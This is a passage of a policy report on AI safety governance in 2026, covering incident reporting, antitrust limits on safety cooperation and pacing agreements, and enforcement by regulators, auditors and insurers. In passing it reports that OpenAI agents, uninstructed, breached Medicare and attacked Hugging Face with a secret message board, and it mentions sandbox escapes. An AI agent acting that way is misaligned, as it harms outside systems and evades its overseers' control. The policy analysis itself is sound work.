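So probably no existing rule required OpenAI to tell Australia earlier. Even a stricter version of SB 53 might not have required it, because reports under that law go to a Californian office. Head Topics reported that the agent had broken no current Australian law. The police gave a narrower reason for not investigating, which was that nobody had formally reported a crime.

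The gap may soon narrow. On 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave an expert group two months to recommend ways of strengthening the state's AI safety laws, according to Fladgate. A lower threshold would catch many more incidents, but lawmakers could keep the numbers manageable by requiring reports only when an agent reaches a system outside the company. Developers would not have to report the thousands of smaller failures inside their own sandboxes.

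### What pilots get in return

Nvidia and the Linux Foundation both compare SAFE to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for civil aviation. That system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

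The Federal Aviation Administration first tried to collect reports itself. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could ground them, so NASA took over in 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots and does not compete with airlines.

A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller can report a mistake and get three kinds of protection:

- NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.
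- The FAA can't use the report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.
- If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence, provided that the mistake was not deliberate, the person reported it within ten days, and they have a clean record for the past five years.

SAFE would copy the confidentiality but not the protection from punishment, which a private alliance can't give because it can't bind regulators or courts. The FAA can offer that protection only because it has a penalty to waive. A developer in 2026 had more to fear from newspapers, customers and lawsuits than from a regulator, so even a government promise not to fine it would have been worth fairly little.

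Removing developers' names from reports would do little to hide their identity, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of American pilots. A report about a thousand agents and a secret message board would be easy to trace to OpenAI.

The aviation system also takes reports from individuals, while SAFE would rely mainly on organisations. If an engineer at OpenAI could have reported a worrying log confidentially, the warning might have got out before the company settled its official position. SB 53 protects some employees who warn of catastrophic dangers, but describing a mistake you have made or seen is easier than accusing your employer of endangering the public.

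Justin Boitano of Nvidia also compared the software around an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Flight recorders are used in crash investigations, where investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, whereas NASA relies mostly on what people choose to report. AI developers could use both approaches, since good logs help to explain a known attack and confidential reports from staff help to uncover near misses.

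### Australia's attempt at a duty

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. He told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the recommendation was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The reporting would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, which is much wider than the Californian law. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't check how well they support the recommendations.

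Albanese plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that can impose significant penalties. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from those penalties, according to Head Topics. This is closer to the aviation bargain than anything SAFE could offer, because the government could both impose penalties and waive them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a legal duty to report incidents. Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its voluntary notices, and that a law would give it "clear expectations". A law would also spare a company some of the embarrassment of being the only one to report an incident.

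The length of the reporting period and its starting point are still undecided. If the period starts when a company discovers an incident, a developer that rarely checks its logs will have little to report and will seldom miss a deadline. To address this, Australia could also require developers to monitor agents that can reach the internet and to keep the logs. If the alarm OpenAI had installed by October had been in place earlier, the company might have learned of the Medicare breach in June.

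## Does competition law stand in the way, and should it?

American competition law, usually called antitrust law, probably lets developers share most of what they know about safety and agree on many common safeguards. Agreeing to slow development is much legally riskier. By late 2026, customers had sued four companies over a slowdown agreement that may not exist, and Congress was considering an antitrust exemption that the law's enforcers thought unnecessary.

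### Agreements that restrain trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the two methods courts use to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without asking what effect they had. Examples include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason" by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, and the choice between the two methods often decides the case.

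A safety motive protects an agreement between competitors less than one might expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. One of the experts whose views were collected in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the ruling arguably prevents officials from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety. Developers can still argue that a safeguard gives customers a better product, since competition is supposed to produce that benefit.

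Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that withholds a model on its own, as OpenAI did in September, does not break it.

### Three agreements, from safest to riskiest

In a 2021 article in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined where cooperation between AI companies might conflict with competition law and how to reduce the conflict. Three hypothetical agreements show how the risk of conflict rises.

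Developer A might give developers B and C its test for whether agents will break out of a sandbox. Each would run the test on its own models and decide what to do about the results, without any agreement to produce less. This resembles sharing technical information about cyberattacks, which federal enforcers said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

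The risk grows if the developers also exchange test results for unreleased models. If B learns that A's next model has failed a test and won't be ready until June, B can delay its own release or raise its prices. OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a contract in the autumn that would largely avoid this risk. Fladgate reports that each would test the other's commercially available models and guarantee not to keep the other's data.

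If five developers agreed not to run a hacking test without a sealed network and a monitor that can end the run, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. This minimum safeguard would cost money, but each company would still choose what to build and when to release it.

The main danger is that the standard shuts out a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down approval of plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they were not immune from antitrust liability. An AI equivalent might be a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a model after release. That would exclude developers who let people download their models, because they cannot withdraw the downloaded copies.

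Suppose four developers with nearly all the sales agree not to train a larger model for six months. They have no joint project, and the agreement only limits what each of them does. A court might treat it as an agreement to produce less and refuse to hear evidence about safety. The developers could reply that judges should look carefully at such an unfamiliar arrangement before condemning it, but even under the rule of reason they would have to overcome *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

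Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. Ten million customers paying $20 a month would spend $1.2 billion over the six months. If a jury decided the slowdown had made their subscriptions worth 10% less, the loss would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million.

Some proposals fall between a safeguard and a slowdown. Holland & Knight describe a capability checkpoint, where a model that can exploit software at a certain success rate has to pass agreed alignment tests before its developer continues. The checkpoint works like a minimum safeguard if a careful developer can pass in two weeks, but if nobody knows how to pass, the companies have agreed to a pause.

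### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies made an illegal pact, largely on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI publicly welcomed Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The complaint also cites the employees' letter from July (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to the companies doing it together.

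The subscribers' case looks difficult to win. Three executives praised a rival's essay, but that is not obviously an agreement, and none of them named a speed or a date. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that another judge dismissed claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. Chatbot subscribers may have similar trouble proving that they would have had a better chatbot. The court does not seem to have ruled on their case by early November.

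A real pacing agreement would be easier to challenge in court. Rivals can only check whether the others are slowing down if the agreement sets definite limits and dates, and those details would give a plaintiff the evidence that this lawsuit seems to lack.

### Existing legal routes

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and to organisations that write standards. If the participants in a research venture, or a standards organisation, notify the government, a successful plaintiff can generally recover only actual losses from them. But Holland & Knight call this "only partial protection" for pacing agreements. An agreement to stop training is not joint research, so the developers in the example would probably still owe $360 million.

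The Act's protection for standard-setting covers the organisation but not the companies taking part in it. To qualify, the organisation has to be open, balance different interests, seek consensus and allow appeals. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would therefore have a legal reason to give smaller developers a real say.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, can issue advisory opinions. Neither a letter nor an opinion prevents customers or state governments from suing, although a court might find the agency's reasoning persuasive. One of the Chamber's experts was also concerned about speed and asked for "prompt (!)" replies.

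General guidance would save companies from asking about every project, but officials withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. One research group has proposed protecting research partners with a combined market share below 25%. That might help small developers, but probably not a group of the largest ones.

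Only Congress can give companies a reliable defence against private lawsuits. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity. The ruling should worry developers who rely on the White House's reported instruction to agree on standards among themselves. Competitors can, however, jointly ask Congress to slow the whole industry, because antitrust law generally exempts lobbying.

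### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements, including those that limit "technical development". Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. This gives them a clearer way to argue for safety than the American *per se* rule does, but if nearly all the leading developers paused together, they would struggle to show that substantial competition remained.

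The European Commission has already punished rivals for holding back technology together. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier, so it is an imperfect comparison with a safety pause.

The Commission also doesn't need to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing software, that it can act against "concerted practices" or exchanges of information. Fladgate reports that in September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite developers to discuss how the EU could support pacing. Her support would not exempt developers from Article 101.

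### What looks safe and what is untested

| Agreement between developers | Position under present US law |
|---|---|
| Sharing jailbreaks, attack methods and lessons from incidents | Looks safe if they leave out prices, costs and release plans |
| Testing each other's released models | Looks safe if each uses the results only for safety |
| Joint safety research | Looks fairly safe, with extra protection if they notify the government |
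| An open standard for sealing test environments | Probably safe if each company still decides what to build and when |
| A certificate that smaller or open-weight developers cannot get | Untested for AI, with a clear risk of unlawful exclusion |
| Capability checkpoints | Untested, and riskier the longer they hold models back |
| A joint pause or a shared limit on computing power | Untested, and possibly illegal *per se* |

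A company can bring in embedded evaluators without much antitrust risk, because this requires no agreement with its rivals. The evaluators would create an antitrust problem if they told one client about another's release plans.

### Does anyone need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or give them "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that they needed no waiver. He compared the work to airlines cooperating on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

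Lehane was defending talks about safety, while Amodei also wanted to limit the pace of progress. By October the request had grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. He told an audience in Washington, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors.

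The Justice Department was more encouraging. Stanley Woodward, who was running its antitrust work, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who had the same role under President Biden, said companies didn't need an exemption for genuine safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it.

Opinions outside government ranged from suspicion to mild support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of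 safety.

The best reply to the sceptics is that legal uncertainty can stop useful cooperation before it starts. A company's lawyers may cancel a joint test that a court would have allowed, because they would take the blame for any legal trouble while the engineers got the benefit. It is hard to know how often this happens. Six developers have shared information through the Frontier Model Forum since 2025 without an exemption, so uncertainty has not prevented that kind of cooperation, and guidance would probably be enough for anything similar. But Amodei was right that a joint slowdown would need more help from the government.

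### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would create an exemption from competition law, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). House members introduced a version the same day, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee, according to U.S. Congress records.

The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against foreign theft. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), claims that Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Such exchanges can help a laboratory copy a model's abilities cheaply. The summary lists Google among the bill's supporters.

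Press accounts have described a narrow exemption for sharing information, but the Senate text goes much further. It would protect companies that:

- exchange information or assistance about a serious AI security risk
- agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce such a risk, provided that they first notify the Justice Department in writing

The risks include weapons, foreign theft, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI self-improvement that could lead to any of these. The kind of pacing agreement Amodei wants would probably qualify.

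Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. A developer whose pause also saved it $1 billion in computing costs might find this difficult. But the companies would not have to wait for the department's approval, and the department could not make their notice public. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their case, or if the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk.

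The drafting leaves one worrying gap. Schiff's office says that price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would stay illegal, but the clause preserving those bans refers only to information sharing, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. The bill also doesn't require the restricted AI to belong to the companies making the agreement. Read literally, it might let three cloud providers agree not to host somebody else's open-weight model, though they would still have to prove their purpose, and a judge might read the text more narrowly. Congress could close the gap by applying the ban on boycotts to agreements to delay or limit AI as well.

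Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but it is unclear whether the exemption remained after later negotiations. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

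### Would common standards shut out smaller developers?

Cohere's Aidan Gomez said Amodei's request to loosen antitrust rules should raise red flags (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He feared that "market-dominant" laboratories would "define the rules and safety standards" for everyone (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Cohere competes with those laboratories, but Gomez was not simply trying to avoid rules, since he wanted the public and governments to find the solutions in consultation with industry, and Cohere later signed the Paris Call.

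The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that heavy rules would burden new companies most and could protect closed developers from open-source models, perhaps their greatest long-term challenge. Open models can threaten closed developers' business because customers can run them without paying the developer for each use.

The cost argument is plausible because many safety costs are fixed. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million.

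Good figures for the real costs are missing. A technology trade group claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is almost no help in working out what a frontier safety standard would cost Cohere.

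Legislators can reduce the burden by exempting smaller companies or less powerful models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, uses the same computing threshold. It puts the lightest duties on companies that only use other developers' tools (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A voluntary standard could use similar limits.

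A common standard can also help small companies, because one clear rule would be cheaper to follow than several conflicting ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the trade group's president, Matt Schruers, argued in December that inconsistent state rules could be particularly expensive for small companies. But Schruers also represents large technology companies that want fewer state laws.

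Size thresholds help open-weight developers much less. Nvidia can easily afford an audit, but a rule that developers must be able to recall their models would exclude its open models however much it spent. Developers could instead agree to test each model before release with its safeguards removed, since users can often remove them from an open model. Some open models would still fail, but because of the harm people could do with them, not because they are open. An open-weight developer that lost customers after failing such a test would have a weaker antitrust complaint than the makers of plastic conduit had.

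## What could hold companies to an agreement?

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have been penalized for breaking a safety promise. Regulators, auditors, insurers and customers could put pressure on a company that broke one, but they differ in what they can find out and how they can respond.

| Source of pressure | What it can find out | What it can impose | Use by early December 2026 |
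|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Internal documents and testimony | An order on future conduct, with fines for breaking it | Investigation under way, no formal action known |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers' accounts | Up to $1 million per violation | No fine known |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Results of annual outside audits | State enforcement | Audits start in 2028 |
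| EU AI Act | Documents, and tests that officials order | Fines, or removal of a model from the EU market | Powers since August 2026, no fine known |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems and conversations with staff | Bad publicity | Working at Anthropic |
| Insurers, customers and cloud providers | Whatever their contracts let them see | Higher costs or lost business | Very little on frontier safety |

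### When a broken promise is deception

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not the company meant it to. The agency can therefore enforce promises that no law required a company to make. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting an order on its future conduct. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had broken the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

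The FTC has also brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary transatlantic privacy schemes. A developer that claimed to follow a safety standard while ignoring its rules could face a similar case. But the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking a later order. In Facebook's case, the fine took eight years.

A promise also has to be specific enough to be proven false. If a developer falsely advertised that an outside auditor had checked all its test environments, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. The White House Accord calls only for "robust" controls, and the FTC would struggle to prove what customers understood by that word. It would also have to show that customers cared about the promise, and someone choosing a chatbot may never think about the developer's test servers.

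A company that openly drops a commitment is even harder to accuse of deception. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, so customers could no longer assume it would pause. The Accord's December deadlines are more useful for showing deception, because a company's claim in January to have hired an auditor would be clearly true or false.

Trump did not seem to expect the FTC to police the Accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the president named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, as the agencies that would catch wrongdoers. The next day the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the industry.

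On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI information demands of more than 50 pages each, and on 26 October it required Anthropic executives to testify, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency asked for marketing materials as well as documents about incidents and safeguards. This suggests it is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. By early November it had announced no action against either company.

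The FTC can demand evidence that outsiders don't normally see. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. An auditor might see such emails only if the company chose to share them.

The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That view would make it harder for a company to blame its model, although nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

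Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Its stock-market listing gives it a separate reason to describe its safety work accurately, because shareholders can sue if it misleads them about something important.

### Laws that turn promises into duties

California's attorney general can sue a large developer that does not follow the safety framework SB 53 requires it to publish. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike the FTC, California can seek a fine for the first violation.

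A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. If the state had a 25% chance of catching a breach, the fine would deter only breaches worth less than $250,000 to the company. A month's head start on a rival could easily be worth more, though bad publicity would add to the deterrent.

A vague framework is also hard to enforce, because the company can dispute what it requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber capability, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

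A company can also rewrite the document. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, and the EU code requires them to send updates to the EU's AI Office, but Zhu points out that neither requires a list of every changed commitment. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework had gone through four versions by July 2026. The company listed the changes but had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its portal, so readers couldn't check the list. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers had changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label.

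A marked-up copy would fix most of this with little effort. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, its marked-up text showed all five material changes that Zhu identified among 61 commitments. A reader who had only Anthropic's written account would have missed one change and learned only part of another. Zhu wants the law to require a list of changes as well as the reasons for them.

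Illinois goes further than California by requiring an independent audit of compliance every year. The audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Until then, a state can learn whether a company follows its framework mainly from what the company and its employees report, and from accidents.

Two California bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with a state agency and let people report misconduct by them. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over harm the models caused. That protection would encourage companies to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to withdraw approval from certifiers that were too lenient.

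### The EU's stronger penalties

The EU AI Act has much larger penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million. With the same 25% chance of getting caught, a fine that size could deter a breach worth up to $150 million to the company.

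The Commission can also demand documents, have independent experts test a model, and restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. It is therefore one of the few bodies that can already stop a frontier model from reaching customers. It has less power over a model that never goes on sale, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Companies can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Both companies must still comply with the Act. Meta has to show its compliance in some other way, so it gains much less by refusing than it would by refusing to join a purely voluntary agreement.

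### The federal bills

A federal law could cover every large American developer, but by early December Congress had not passed one. A draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have had the Commerce Department oversee independent verification organisations and would have overridden state laws on AI models for three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The most developed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

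OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. But Saxena found in September that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Lau and colleagues reported that by 1 December Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require audits of AI that helps build its successors.

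In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test their products. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable", according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September. In late November Cruz was hoping for agreement in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

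Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own. All three proposals would give the government some way to stop a dangerous model, but the details differ:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify it | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Development, release or use inside the company |
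| Senate talks | The government, with a role for federal courts | Not settled | Release |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable danger in the near term that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion | Release or use |

Both the FRONTIER Act (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026) and Anthropic's proposed bill (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026) include an emergency power. Anthropic's version would also require the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Involving a judge would protect companies from a hasty or political order but could slow the response to an emergency.

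The power over internal use would have mattered most in July, but the commerce secretary could not have stopped OpenAI's test without knowing about it, and OpenAI's own leaders did not understand what its agents were doing. To use a power to stop models, the secretary would also need a reliable way to learn about them.

Bills still pending on 3 January will lapse, and the new Democratic majorities will face a president who opposes sweeping federal AI legislation. With 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, Democrats would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and up to 31 in the House to override a veto, so Cruz's position will matter even after he loses his committee chairmanship.

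Some campaigners also fear that a federal law could replace stronger state laws. In a letter of 16 September, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate to require independent audits and to have the government, not the companies, set standards. The coalition also wanted states to keep the right to go further.

### The power to warn and the power to stop

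Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control a system only if they can detect a problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time. Anthropic's embedded evaluators can do the first two but not the third.

*Who Can Say No?* compares this with bank supervision. A bank can't cut off its supervisor's pay, because the money comes from the state or a compulsory levy. A supervisor who finds a problem can ask a question, then issue a warning and then give an order. Banks take the warnings seriously partly because an order may follow.

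For AI, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a common fund to pay the outsiders and a short published list of things they could stop:

- a training run above a set amount of computing power
- the release of a model above a set level of capability
- agents operating outside a sandbox

They think a developer could grant these powers by contract before any law required it. One difficulty is that breaking the contract could cost the company less than complying. Suppose a supervisor orders a month's delay that would cost the developer $200 million, and releasing the model anyway would cost it $50 million in damages. The developer would save $150 million by breaking the contract. The parties could agree on a much larger payment, but American courts generally refuse to enforce payments meant to punish a breach. A court might order the company to comply, though perhaps not in time. A contract could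 therefore work well while the company wants someone to be able to stop it, but much less well if the company changes its mind.

Legal powers don't guarantee action either. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. The Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, and it is not public how much the companies will pay or whether they can replace an auditor whose findings they dislike.

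Unusually good evidence on this question comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They later added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

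The result supports a common fund for AI audits, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the fund from that of the rechecking. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from a new model. An honest AI auditor could still miss a danger that nobody knows how to test for. But honesty would help with simpler questions, such as whether the company sealed a test network or followed up an alert.

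Auditors also need enough access to check a developer's safeguards. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell wants developers to give qualified auditors that access, and wants the auditors to verify safeguards before release. Under Anthropic's draft bill, registered evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The evaluators would then have somewhere to take a warning, as the engineers at Peach Bottom had.

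Even good access is of little use to auditors if the company moves on before they finish. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new generation of models takes to build and how long outsiders take to check it. A check that takes longer than the build is a problem only when the company starts the next generation before anyone has dealt with serious questions about the last. The company could prevent this by saying in advance which questions it must answer before it moves on.

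### Insurers, customers and other private pressure

Victims and customers are already using the courts. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach under a Californian law against unauthorised computer access. The case does not depend on what OpenAI promised, so vague wording in a safety framework would not help it. On 14 October eight states also sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. Lawsuits can force companies to pay and to hand over documents, but usually only after the harm has happened.

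Business customers could act earlier through their contracts. Tam advises companies that use AI to review their agreements with developers for new safety and reporting duties. A large customer could ask for notice of incidents, or for the right to end its contract if the developer fails an audit. But it would care most about its own data and might not ask how well the developer protects everyone else's servers.

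Insurers can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it, and a nuclear insurer has used inspection reports to do this. Many insurers have so far preferred to avoid AI risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses they can add to business policies to exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that excludes the harm has little reason to inspect the developer. A few specialist insurers have begun linking cover for AI agents to safety audits, but insuring a frontier developer against a catastrophe would be a larger step.

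Cloud providers could have much more influence, because a developer can't train a large model without computing power. They could require sealed test environments or suspend service after a serious breach. For now this is only a possibility, and some of the largest providers have close ties to the developers they would have to discipline. An earlier FTC inquiry covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

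Governments could refuse to buy from companies that don't meet a standard. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking every supplier to name who can stop its systems and who outside the company checks them. The American government has used its buying power, but not to demand more caution. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

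### The case against hard rules

Rules could lock in methods that are still immature. In September Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said technological progress had made a House task force's AI recommendations "obsolete", though they were less than two years old. Anthropic had a similar problem when its tests could not show clearly enough whether its models had crossed its own thresholds. A law that required today's tests might make companies spend money on results that no longer meant much.

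Lawmakers can keep some rules from going out of date by fixing the outcome and leaving the method open. A ban on breaking into other people's computers still applies when the tests change. SB 53 also lets companies choose their tests, but this flexibility makes the law easy to satisfy on paper. Audits against standards that a public body updates regularly would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the body can keep up.

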